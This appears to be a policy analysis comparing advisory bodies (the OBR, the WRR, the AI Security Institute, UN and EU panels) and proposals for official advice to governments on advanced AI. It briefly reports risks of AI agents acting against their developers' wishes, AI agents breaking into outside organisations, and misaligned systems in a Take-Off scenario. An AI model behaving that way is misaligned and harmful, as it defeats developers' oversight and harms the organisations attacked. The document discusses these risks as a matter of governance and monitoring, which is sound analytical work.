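| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption and little growth; job losses stay within certain sectors; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Significant adoption and modest growth; considerable job losses; security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work; many new roles and an economic boom; systems are mostly secure |
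| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | People drop out of most tasks; widespread job losses; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth but widespread job losses; companies and countries race and neglect safety; misaligned systems, which do not act as their developers intended, pose severe risks |

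The WRR's report on AI and the Welsh Commissioner's recommendations leave out the Take-Off scenario. It would be a natural starting point for the fast version of the wage scenario that the OBR has not published. But the office that wrote Take-Off describes futures in words and ratings, so the OBR would still have to put numbers on wages, profits and growth.

The office created its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five critical uncertainties, such as capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026, the office rewrote the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects employment.

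Ministers and the public did not get equal access to the first set. The office included short versions of the five scenarios in its paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which the government released in October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit. It published the full report, with the full method and evidence, only in April 2025, when the report was well over a year old. No rule required the office to publish it sooner.

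The new set of scenarios is fairly blunt for a government document, concluding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The office can print this because it says the report is not a statement of policy, and because the scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene. This assumption also lets a department test its own plan against each scenario. But the office neither recommends a plan nor estimates how likely each scenario is, so a department with money to prepare for only one or two gets no help in choosing.

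Departments are free to ignore the scenarios. The office reports that departments used the first set widely, and it offers help to those that want to apply the second. It does not publish which policies failed the test. Citing the evaluation group METR, the office said that as of February 2026 models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. By November METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Nothing obliges the office to update the scenarios in 2027. A fixed timetable would also help, as the OBR's regular reports show.

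### Advice to many governments at once

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A single hostile government could not block the panel, not even the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies.

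The resolution gives the panel something close to a standing duty to report, by requiring a summary report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The Assembly chose this broad subject, and the panel decides what to emphasise within it. The remit excludes military uses, which is a large omission. The report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain what is known about a risk but cannot tell governments which law to pass. The resolution scheduled the first report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

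The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar limit but a narrower subject, general-purpose AI and its risks. The governments that met at Bletchley Park chose the subject, but no law or treaty backs the mandate they gave. Bengio and the other writers take comments from an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The report depends for its secretariat on the AI Security Institute, a British directorate that also has no statutory basis.

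The second edition came out in February 2026. Two shorter updates had come out the previous autumn because an annual report was too slow for the subject. No parliament had to change a mandate to allow them, which is an advantage of having few rules. A body with a standing duty to report once a year can easily get into the habit of reporting only then.

Neither group has privileged access to companies' internal tests, and no government has to reply to either one. Because they write for countries with very different economies, they can tell a Dutch minister that AI may displace office workers, but not how this would affect the Dutch disability funds or wage tax revenue. They are also barred from making recommendations, so even a willing government has to work out the consequences itself.

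### The features each body lacks

Measured against the six design features, the bodies compare as follows:

| Feature | EU scientific panel | AI Security Institute | Government Office for Science | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU law | No statute | No statute | UN resolution | Agreement between governments |
| Choice of subject | Free, but alerts must concern a model | Free in practice | Free in practice | Free within a broad annual remit | Free within general-purpose AI |
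| Access to information | Through the AI Office | With companies' consent | No right to company data | Existing research | Mainly published research |
| Right to publish | Unclear for alerts | None in law; publishes often | None in law; publishes, sometimes late | Yearly report | Writers control the contents |
| Duty to respond | Decision in two weeks, without reasons | None | None | None | None |
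| Protection | Two-year terms; no budget of its own | None in law | None in law | Three-year terms | None in law |

The duty to respond is the feature most often missing. Only the EU panel can force a decision, and only about a model.

The table also contains evidence against the need for a statute. The AI Security Institute and the Government Office for Science publish freely without one, and the *International AI Safety Report* has no statute behind it either. Their 2026 output on advanced AI is more detailed than anything from the WRR, the CPB or the Welsh Commissioner, which have statutes and were free to take up the subject. The EU panel has the strongest legal basis of the five but had published little of its own by December, when it was only six months old. Technical staff and an interest in the subject seem to have mattered more than legal protection.

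This freedom has not been tested hard so far, because British governments of both main parties have wanted the country to lead on AI safety, and the institute's warnings have mostly supported their policy. The Hungarian Fiscal Council also published freely, but it lost that freedom after it criticised a government budget. A minister whose growth plan depended on a particular AI company could cancel the institute's next report by email, and the public might not find out.

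A statute would not fully prevent that, as the closures in Israel, Hungary and the United States showed, but it would make a clear difference to access to companies. A government can let its scientists publish whatever they like without passing a law, but it needs one to force OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over an unreleased model.

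## Proposals for a new advisory body on AI

The AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge that the OBR lacks, but not the OBR's legal protection. Think tanks, a campaign group and a Dutch member of parliament have all proposed changes that might help combine the two. Their proposals describe what the new body should do in much more detail than how to protect it from the government it advises.

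### An Office for Superintelligence

In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, the former Downing Street adviser Ed de Minckwitz (2025) argued that Britain's political and regulatory structures do not fit the speed, scale and scope of technological change. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intelligence across most fields. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the report proposes an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the OBR. The office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well the government has prepared.

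The report also calls for a "superintelligence council" of AI ministers, one from each department, responsible for rolling five-year and ten-year strategies. These strategies would make the auditors' work much easier, because checking whether a department has carried out its own strategy is more straightforward than auditing something as vague as "preparedness".

Guidance and audit fit together less well. If the office advised a health board on planning for AI and audited the plan a year later, it would partly be judging its own advice and would have a reason to be lenient. Wales has an Auditor General, separate from the Future Generations Commissioner, to do the audits. The OBR avoids the problem because it is barred from commenting on the merits of policies, but an office that guided departments could not work under that restriction.

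City AM does not report what legal basis, appointments or budget the office would have. If it followed the OBR in these respects, it would have strong legal protection, but no right to information from AI companies and no control over its funding. A statute copied from the OBR's would also not give the office the OBR's influence, because ministers need a forecast for every Budget but can govern without an audit of their preparations for AI.

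The name "Office for Superintelligence" is also a weakness, because it contains a prediction. If AI progress slowed, the office's staff would have an incentive to keep forecasting superintelligence, and its critics would have an easy case for closing it. By contrast, Parliament gave the OBR a subject, the sustainability of the public finances, and left it to work out whether they are sustainable. Giving the new office a duty to report on how well government would cope with each of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* would avoid most of these problems. Supporters of the name could reply that an office with a blander remit would end up focusing on chatbots and procurement, as the Welsh Commissioner's work on AI has. That is a fair worry, but the law could name advanced AI as the subject without assuming how far it will develop.

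The report had influential supporters in both main parties. William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword. City AM also lists endorsements from Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister, and the Labour MP Kanishka Narayan, who has since become the AI minister. Even so, the government does not appear to have created the office or the ministerial council by late 2026. The report's supporters may not agree with every recommendation in its 107 pages, and Keir Starmer, the prime minister it was written for, has left office.

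### A Dutch council of AI experts

Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, submitted a memorandum on AI to the Tweede Kamer on 25 June 2026 (*Geleidende brief*, 2026). Members of the house can use such a memorandum to propose policies without drafting a bill. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* contains seventeen proposals, including a tax on companies that replace workers with AI and a treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Proposal 11 is to "finally" set up an AI council.

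Part of the case for the advisory body is that politicians seldom raise AI. Dassen counted three motions on AI among the 5,010 that members of the house introduced in 2022, and an average of about 25 a year since then. Forty of the AI motions mainly concerned the technology's opportunities, while eight asked for regulation. The 2026 coalition agreement mentions AI twice and asylum 31 times. Motions are a crude measure of attention, because members also discuss AI in committees.

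In 2023, Volt asked for a ministry-by-ministry analysis of how AI would affect jobs, policymaking and the government's own work. Prime Minister Mark Rutte called the idea too bureaucratic. The house passed Volt's motion anyway, and the responsible state secretary replied with what Dassen describes as a generic letter. This account comes from Volt, which was disappointed with the outcome. Parliament had asked the question but depended on the ministries for an answer. A body with its own staff and a right to publish could have written the analysis without them.

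Dassen's proposed council would bring together academics, other experts and business specialists from several disciplines. It would advise the government on new trends, legal risks and economic opportunities. It would also recommend how to attract AI companies and scientific talent to the Netherlands and Europe and keep them there. Dassen wants the cabinet to set it up as soon as possible.

Dassen calls the council independent but specifies none of the six design features, so how it worked would depend heavily on the cabinet's choices. A standing council under the Framework Act would need a statute, which takes time. A temporary one could start sooner by royal decree, which suits Dassen's sense of urgency, but a later cabinet could let it expire.

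The proposed membership also raises the problem of industry ties. A council that excluded everyone with business experience would know less about advanced AI. But Dassen's council would also have to attract AI companies, which gives its members a reason not to publish warnings that might deter those companies. Dassen wants only "like-minded" companies, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it. The EU bars people who work for AI providers from its scientific panel. A looser rule might be enough for the Dutch council, such as letting company experts give evidence but not vote on the advice. The cabinet could leave the search for companies and talent to the economics ministry.

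The history of Britain's former AI Council is a warning for proposals to create a new advisory body. *New National Purpose*, an earlier report from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, urged the government to dissolve the council and to strengthen the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, by having it report directly to the prime minister. A government in a hurry may prefer a team that can test models over a council of eminent people who meet occasionally and cannot do such testing.

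### The government's replies

On the day the memorandum reached parliament, Dassen also asked the government, in a committee debate, to form an "AI council of ministers", a separate idea despite the similar name. State Secretary Aerdts (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, rejected it five days later because a ministerial taskforce on prosperity and the business climate already covered AI. This is a reasonable objection to a second committee of ministers, though a taskforce with an economic remit may not spend much time on safety. The objection does not apply to a council of outside experts, which Aerdts did not reject. Aerdts added that the cabinet was reviewing how best to secure technical knowledge of AI within government.

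A new council might duplicate the work of the WRR, which is already free to study AI. The council could add the technical knowledge and speed that the WRR's study of AI lacked, but the WRR might achieve much the same for less money by hiring a few engineers. However, parliament cannot order the WRR to study AI, so members who wanted regular advice on AI could not rely on the WRR for it.

In its formal reply to the memorandum, *Reactie op de initiatiefnota 'Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI'* (2026), dated 25 September, the government thanked Dassen for the recommendations and agreed that the impact of AI on the economy and society would only increase. In *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed on 6 November, the Dutch cabinet wrote that AI could profoundly change the labour market, government and national security, and that this change was already well under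 way. These statements make it harder to dismiss the memorandum as alarmist, but they do not commit anyone to creating a council. No council appears to have started work by early December.

Dassen has some support inside the coalition. Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the CDA, supported seriously considering new rules for AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026). Supporting new rules does not necessarily mean supporting another advisory council.

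### Should the AI Security Institute become a regulator?

In Britain, much of the argument is about the future of an existing body, the AI Security Institute. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and people from industry, universities and civil society, proposed putting the body, then called the AI Safety Institute, on a statutory footing. The body would have "operational freedom and limited political control", and would advise the government, existing regulators and the public without being a regulator itself. It would also develop methods for testing models, promote international standards, and support outside assessments of companies' safety practices.

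The Tony Blair Institute argues that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another advisory body, was less effective because it never became independent, although the government had intended it to. The Institute suggests the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data, as a model. The Guardian is independent of the health department by statute, while a separate body, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the power to enforce data law.

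The paper also warned against defining the institute's role solely in terms of national security, five months before ministers gave it its present name.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to have much more power. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- A **training licence** for developers whose models use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. They would have to submit plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down.
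- A **compute licence** for data centres and cloud providers with capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An **application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

Even below these thresholds, the regulator would also ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any that improve or develop other AI systems. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise the Board on new capabilities and risks.

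ControlAI points out that the government has already promised to make the institute a statutory body. That would not by itself make it a regulator, since the Office for Budget Responsibility is also a statutory body and regulates nobody. The Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI agree that the institute should be statutory, but disagree about whether the people who study advanced AI should also have the power to stop it.

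### What an adviser gains and loses by enforcing

The main benefit would be better information, because a developer that needed a licence would have to answer the AI Security Institute's questions, whereas cooperation is now voluntary. Staff who discovered a dangerous capability could also order the company to deal with it without first persuading a minister. A single body would also make better use of the few people who can test advanced models, since a separate regulator would have to compete with both the institute and the companies to hire them.

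The Tony Blair Institute thinks the institute would no longer be trusted as a technical body if it had enforcement powers. A company is likely to be more open with a tester who cannot fine it. This argument still has some force, but less than in 2024, because access based on goodwill has since come under threat. The paper also argued that restrictive rules were not justified at the time, because existing systems posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks. That judgement is now out of date, because Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 over its hacking ability, and AI agents have since broken into outside organisations.

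A stronger argument for keeping the two jobs apart, which does not depend on companies' goodwill, is that a regulator has to defend its own decisions. If it had licensed a model in March, it would be reluctant to publish a report in June showing that the model was dangerous. Its lawyers would also want to check every publication, since a company could use a careless sentence to challenge a ruling. For similar reasons, Britain has separate bodies to investigate air accidents and regulate airlines, and the investigators can criticise the regulator.

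Licensing would also take a lot of staff time. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the 10²⁵ operations that trigger a training licence. The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Staff would have to answer every application, while nobody would be waiting for the studies the institute chose to write itself.

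Finally, a regulator would face more opposition than an advisory body. Companies would lobby against a body that could close down their products, and ministers would care much more about who ran it. The ban on AI that improves AI would cause conflict at once because, as Dassen notes, AI models can already develop new ones. ControlAI would accept that conflict, since it regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. But the list of banned systems would commit its regulator to a particular view of the future. The Board could adjust the technical thresholds as evidence came in, but it could not easily conclude that a ban central to its mandate was a mistake.

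A compromise would be to give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, but leave licences and penalties to a separate regulator that must consider its findings. The AI Security Institute could then criticise both the companies and the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that a new regulator may eventually be necessary, and reports disagreement about whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill. It had earlier favoured a closer link between research and regulation. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a forum post about a previous report, describes a proposed national laboratory called Sentinel that would become the "brain" of an AI regulator. The proposal's reasoning was that controlling AI is still a research problem, so regulators need researchers close by. That is true, but the two could work closely together under separate management.

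Another weak point is that the Tony Blair Institute does not propose a guaranteed budget for the AI Security Institute. It asks the AI Security Institute to publish more about its funding and sees a strong case for companies to contribute to the cost of testing. If companies do pay, a compulsory levy fixed by law would be much safer than voluntary contributions, which a company could withdraw after a bad result.

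By December 2026 the government was considering compulsory tests before companies release new models, but it had not changed the institute's status. The proposals for new or changed bodies settle the following points:

| Proposal | Features it specifies | Features it leaves open | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for Superintelligence | None in City AM's account, beyond the OBR as a model | How closely it would follow the OBR on all six | Apparently not created |
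| Dutch AI council (Dassen) | None; only members, tasks and who sets it up | All six | Government has replied; apparently no council yet |
| Independent institute (Tony Blair Institute) | Statute; operational freedom; a mandate to share information with regulators and the public | Compulsory access to models; duty to respond; appointments and budget | Institute still part of a ministry |
| Institute as regulator (ControlAI) | Statute; information from companies through licences | Choice of subject; right to publish; duty to respond; appointments and budget | Institute still has no power over companies |

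None of these descriptions includes a duty to respond, which is surprising because a minister needs only a few officials for a few weeks to answer a report.

### Using institutions that already exist

Parliaments could also do more of this work themselves. In February 2026, Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, urged the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future, citing Finland and Lithuania as models. Finland's parliament created its committee in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's members are politicians, who prepare parliament's response to a report on the future that each government submits. Walker wants the Welsh committee to scrutinise long-term policy across the Senedd and the government, and to improve public understanding of it.

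A committee of this kind can normally choose its own inquiries and publish its conclusions, and ministers cannot dismiss its members. But its membership changes after elections, and a new majority may discontinue the committee. Its members have many other duties and rarely have a technical background. They can question an AI company in public but cannot test its models. The Commissioner's account of the proposal does not mention staff, a budget or a duty on ministers to reply, and the idea is not specific to AI. The committee appears to have still been a proposal in late 2026.

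Such a committee would probably be most useful as a partner for an advisory body, as the Treasury Committee at Westminster is for the OBR. An adviser on AI with such a partner would have defenders in several parties, which the OTA badly needed in 1995.

Alongside the AI council, Dassen's memorandum proposes expanding the Tweede Kamer's own research service to address the shortage of technical knowledge. The service would carry out independent studies of AI and possible legislation, and ministers would not control this work. However, members' requests could fill the researchers' time, as committee requests largely did at the OTA.

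Another option is to add AI to the duties of a body that already has legal protection. Dassen proposes this for the Dutch central bank, which would assess how exposed banks and pension funds are to AI-related losses and develop stress tests in which AI rapidly lowers the value of investments in traditional technology and service companies. A fiscal council could have a similar duty to publish estimates, perhaps every two years, of how several paths for AI would affect tax revenue, spending and debt.

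For the OBR, Parliament could do this with a short amendment to the 2011 act. The OBR would keep its existing protections, and the amendment could also set a deadline for the Treasury's response. The OBR published its scenario of falling wages without being required to, so the amendment would mainly ensure that it kept returning to the subject under a future chair with other interests. If AI turned out to matter less than expected, the OBR could meet the duty by saying so in a few pages. But the duty would cover only the public finances, not loss of control or faults in widely used models.

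The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written with RAND Europe and several universities and research institutes, proposes a one-off report instead of a permanent body. It recommends that the President of the European Commission request an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A one-off report needs no statute, could begin quickly and would not leave a permanent office in place if its assumptions proved wrong. However, it would be written only if the President requested it, and nobody would have to update it. The paper estimates that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Because that range is so wide, the Commission would probably need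 a second report before it had carried out the first one's recommendations.

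## Whether such a mandate would help governments prepare for advanced AI

Most of the proposals for a new adviser on AI leave open the design features that existing bodies have settled in very different ways:

| Feature | WRR | CPB | OBR | Welsh Commissioner | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Own act | Short act of 1947; ministers wrote the working rules | Own act | Well-being of Future Generations Act | EU AI Act |
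| Choice of subject | Free | Free, but the minister can add work | Free within the public finances; no alternative policies | Free within seven well-being goals | Free, but alerts must concern a model |
| Access to information | Right to government information; companies may refuse | No legal right; relies on official statistics | Right to government information; none over companies | Public bodies report on their objectives; companies have no duties | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees |
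| Right to publish | After the cabinet has taken note | Duty to publish, under ministers' rules | Duty to publish and to inform Parliament | Duty to report before each election; free to publish research | Opinions are public; unclear for alerts |
| Duty to respond | Public reply, mostly by custom | None | Treasury replies within a year | Comply or explain after a formal review only | Decision on an alert in two weeks, without reasons |
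| Protection of appointments and budget | Five-year terms; no protected budget | Seven-year term for the director; no protection from cuts | Five-year terms, with parliament's consent; three-year budget promise | Seven-year term; yearly budget | Two-year terms; no budget of its own |

For AI, the most important difference is access to information. Only the EU panel has a way to obtain company documents, and the AI Office can block it.

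Duties to respond are strictest where the subject is narrow, such as one AI model or one public body's conduct. Broad reports on the future get slower answers or none. How well a government would cope with advanced AI is a very broad subject, and none of the five bodies has a strict duty to respond on a comparable subject.

The six features do not include a timetable, which matters for a subject that changes quickly. The OBR has to return to the long-term public finances every year, whereas the WRR and the EU panel can leave a subject alone indefinitely.

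The executive can cut the budget of each of the five bodies. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission by the Resolution Foundation think tank to the Treasury Committee, points out that the OBR negotiates for its money from within the Treasury's own allocation. Of the 35 national fiscal institutions in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only five get no special treatment when governments set budgets, and the OBR has the widest remit of those five. The CPB has a much weaker legal basis than the OBR but about three times the staff. A parliament could easily pass a good statute for such a body without giving it the capacity to do the work.

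### From noticing an issue to changing a decision

An advisory body helps a government prepare only if it notices an issue, publishes on it, gets a hearing and changes a decision.

A mandate is most useful for getting findings published, because once the law requires a body to publish them, a minister can prevent publication only by breaking or amending the law.

A mandate does less to help a body notice important developments. Parliament can give the body time, information and a subject it must return to, but noticing still depends on its staff. The CPB and the Welsh Commissioner were free to study advanced AI and mostly studied other things, while the AI Security Institute took up the subject without a statute. A duty that names advanced AI would at least require a body to write about it, though one with no technical staff could meet that duty by repeating the previous year's news coverage.

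A duty to respond produces a written answer by a deadline, but it cannot make a minister read the report. Officials can draft the reply by listing existing programmes, as they did in response to much of the WRR's advice on AI.

No advisory mandate can secure a changed decision, and in a democracy it should not, since ministers must be free to refuse advice.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this limits the benefit. Suppose that, without a mandate, each of the four steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others. All four then succeed one time in sixteen. A law that guarantees publication doubles the chance to one in eight. If a duty to respond also raised the chance of a hearing from a half to three-quarters, the overall chance would reach about one in five. In practice the steps are not independent, since staff probably look harder when they expect somebody to listen.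 But a mandate that guarantees publication, the easiest step, still leaves most of the problem in place.

### What fiscal councils have achieved

The best-measured evidence on whether independent advice changes what governments do comes from fiscal councils, because researchers can check budget figures. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, counted 39 of these councils worldwide at the end of 2016, two-thirds of them created after 2007.

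The study covered 27 EU countries, which have had to publish comparable budget plans since 1999. For each country and year, it compared the government's forecast with the outcome as estimated a year later, to test whether the gap was smaller when a council was active. It controlled for permanent differences between countries, shocks that hit all of them in the same year, public debt, the state of the economy and how strict a country's fiscal rules were.

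| Outcome | Estimated effect of having a council | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | 0.3 points lower | Could easily be chance |
| Optimism of budget forecasts | 0.7% of GDP lower | Weak |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | No improvement | None |
| Size of errors in budget forecasts | 1.1% of GDP smaller | Moderate |
| Compliance with budget and spending rules | 1.1% of GDP better | Moderate |

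The budget figures exclude interest payments. "Moderate" here means that if councils made no difference, results this large would occur by chance in somewhat under one case in ten, which is a fairly lenient test. The effects are large if they are real, since reducing the error by 1.1% of GDP would cut the average error by about two-thirds. Beetsma and colleagues measured compliance by how far a country ended up inside or outside the limit set by its own rule. They found no improvement for rules about total debt, which changes slowly and depends heavily on events outside finance ministers' control.

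Careful governments may be the ones that create councils, which could explain why countries with councils have healthier budgets. Comparing each country with itself over time removes this problem if the carefulness is permanent, as with a country that has always disliked debt. It doesn't help if a government became more careful and created a council in the same year for the same reason. To separate the effect of councils from the effect of carefulness, the researchers looked for an outside factor that affected the creation of councils but not the quality of budgets, and could not find one. An earlier IMF study by Debrun and Kinda, which they cite, found that countries with councils had healthier budgets but could not rule out that the healthier budgets came first.

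EU rules reduce the problem a little. From 2011 they required member states to have an independent body monitor fiscal rules, so some governments created a council because they had to. But those requirements followed the European debt crisis, when lenders and neighbouring governments were pressing the same countries to budget more carefully anyway.

The study tested whether councils with particular features, such as legal independence or a protected budget, did better than others, and could not identify any feature that mattered more. This is its most useful result for designing an AI body. It also judged the record of comply-or-explain rules to be unclear and mixed. The sample had too few councils to prove that safeguards are useless, and the closures in Hungary and the United States are a good reason to want them. The statistics support having a council but do not show which of the six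 features makes it work.

Curtice and colleagues cite academic estimates that effective fiscal rules monitored by an independent institution lower government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. On British public debt of about £3.1 trillion, that would save £37 billion to £55 billion a year. Even a small share of that saving would be many times what the OBR costs.

The estimate has three weaknesses, though. It covers fiscal rules and a monitoring body together, so it does not show what the OBR adds to the rules. It also applies the lower rate to the whole debt, although the government fixed the interest on much of that debt years ago. The selection problem applies here too, because investors may charge careful governments less interest whether or not they have a council. The Resolution Foundation cites the "mini-budget" of 2022 as support, when ministers announced large tax cuts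 without an OBR forecast and markets reacted badly. That episode is suggestive, but investors may have disliked the tax cuts as much as the missing forecast.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Fiscal councils have no power over budgets, so they can affect them only by influencing other people. The theoretical paper *Fiscal Councils* models a council that helps voters see whether a deficit reflects bad luck or bad policy. A government that expects voters to see the difference has less reason to overspend. Investors can also penalize overspending, and faster than voters can, by charging the government a higher interest rate the same day.

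Markets and voters would put less pressure on a government to heed an adviser on AI than to heed a fiscal council. Lenders do not charge a government more for failing to prepare its hospitals for a fault in a widely used model. Voters could punish the government only after the fault occurred, and they might well blame the company instead. The nearest substitute for this pressure is a duty on the government to respond to the advice. The proposals for new bodies don't include one, which is a more serious omission than it would be for a fiscal council.

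Beetsma and his co-authors also suggest why councils seemed to improve budget forecasts but not growth forecasts. Many banks and institutes forecast growth, so a government that strays far from their forecasts looks foolish with or without a council. But without a council, the government has almost sole access to the information that budget forecasts depend on.

The same reasoning suggests that an official AI body would add most by assessing the government's readiness, so it should spend most of its effort there and rely on others' forecasts of the technology. Plenty of outsiders already forecast what AI models will be able to do, and one more forecast would change little. But hardly anybody outside government can find out which public services depend on which models, how quickly a tax authority could replace a failed system, or whether any ministry has a plan for rapid job losses. A body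 with the OBR's right to government information could answer these questions.

### Yearly reports on a monthly subject

Public finances usually change slowly enough for a yearly report to remain useful until the next one, but AI capabilities may not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation group METR, found that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

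A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. At that rate, METR's November figure of 27 hours for public models would reach 270 hours, or about seven working weeks, after one year. After two years it would reach 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time.

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon at this rate |
|---|---|---|
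| 2 weeks | AI Office's decision on an alert | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | Reply under the Dutch Framework Act | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | OBR's sustainability report, or the Treasury's reply to it | 10 times |
| 2 years | A report every second year | 100 times |
| 3 years and 5 months | The WRR's study of AI, from request to publication | 2,700 times |

If the OBR published a finding on AI in July and the Treasury took the full year it is allowed to respond, the evidence would be well over a year old by the time the response arrived, and models would have improved more than tenfold on this measure.

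The lower rows are not predictions, because the trend may slow and it covers mainly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks with less checkable answers.

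The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress, so a government would reach much the same conclusion about how often it needs advice whichever estimate was right.

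Another reason for a body to concentrate on the government's exposure is that a yearly report on it is often enough, whereas a description of what models can do goes out of date within months. The OBR's finding that Britain taxes wages much more heavily than profits will stay true until a Chancellor changes the rates, however fast AI develops. The same goes for a finding that four hospitals in a region rely on one supplier.

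The law could set a minimum frequency for reports and let the body publish short updates whenever it sees a reason. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tentatively planned quarterly revisions, but its summer edition came out late because the staff were busy with other work. A body of fifty people with yearly duties would also find quarterly updates difficult. Ministers would have to reply faster too, because frequent reports are of little use if ministers are allowed a year to answer each one.

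### Evidence that companies hold

A fiscal council can do its job with access to government files, because they contain tax receipts and spending plans. For advanced AI, companies hold much of the important evidence, including data on how much their unreleased models speed up the development of the next ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of an outsider trying to find out how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access, and METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its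 main conclusions. It had also secured in advance the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

A minister reading the assessment therefore learns that something important may be happening, but cannot check why METR thinks so. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible, because a company that expects AI to double its rate of progress should let the public judge the evidence. But Anthropic's reason has some merit, and a government worried about a race between AI developers might also prefer that the details stay unpublished.

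Companies' own reports are a poor basis for official advice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the small sample and question wording made the results weak evidence about overall risk. An official body that based its advice on such reports would repeat their mistakes.

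Voluntary access can work well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. But a company with something alarming to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

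A statute could improve on these terms by requiring a company to show the body any evidence it asked for, while letting the company object to publication of particular details. The body would keep METR's right to say that it had left out something its conclusion depended on. Ministers and the public would still have to trust the body's judgement, which is harder than trusting the OBR's, because any economist can repeat much of the OBR's work from its published spreadsheets. A national parliament would also struggle to enforce the right to see evidence against a company with no staff or data centres in the country. For the Netherlands or Wales, arrangements with the EU or the AI Security Institute look more realistic than a separate national power.

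### No equivalent of debt or GDP

The OBR can use debt as a share of GDP to report on the public finances. Economists disagree about the definitions, but everyone can see whether the number rose. A government can set a target for it, and anyone can later compare the forecast with the outcome. The study of 27 countries was possible only because such numbers exist.

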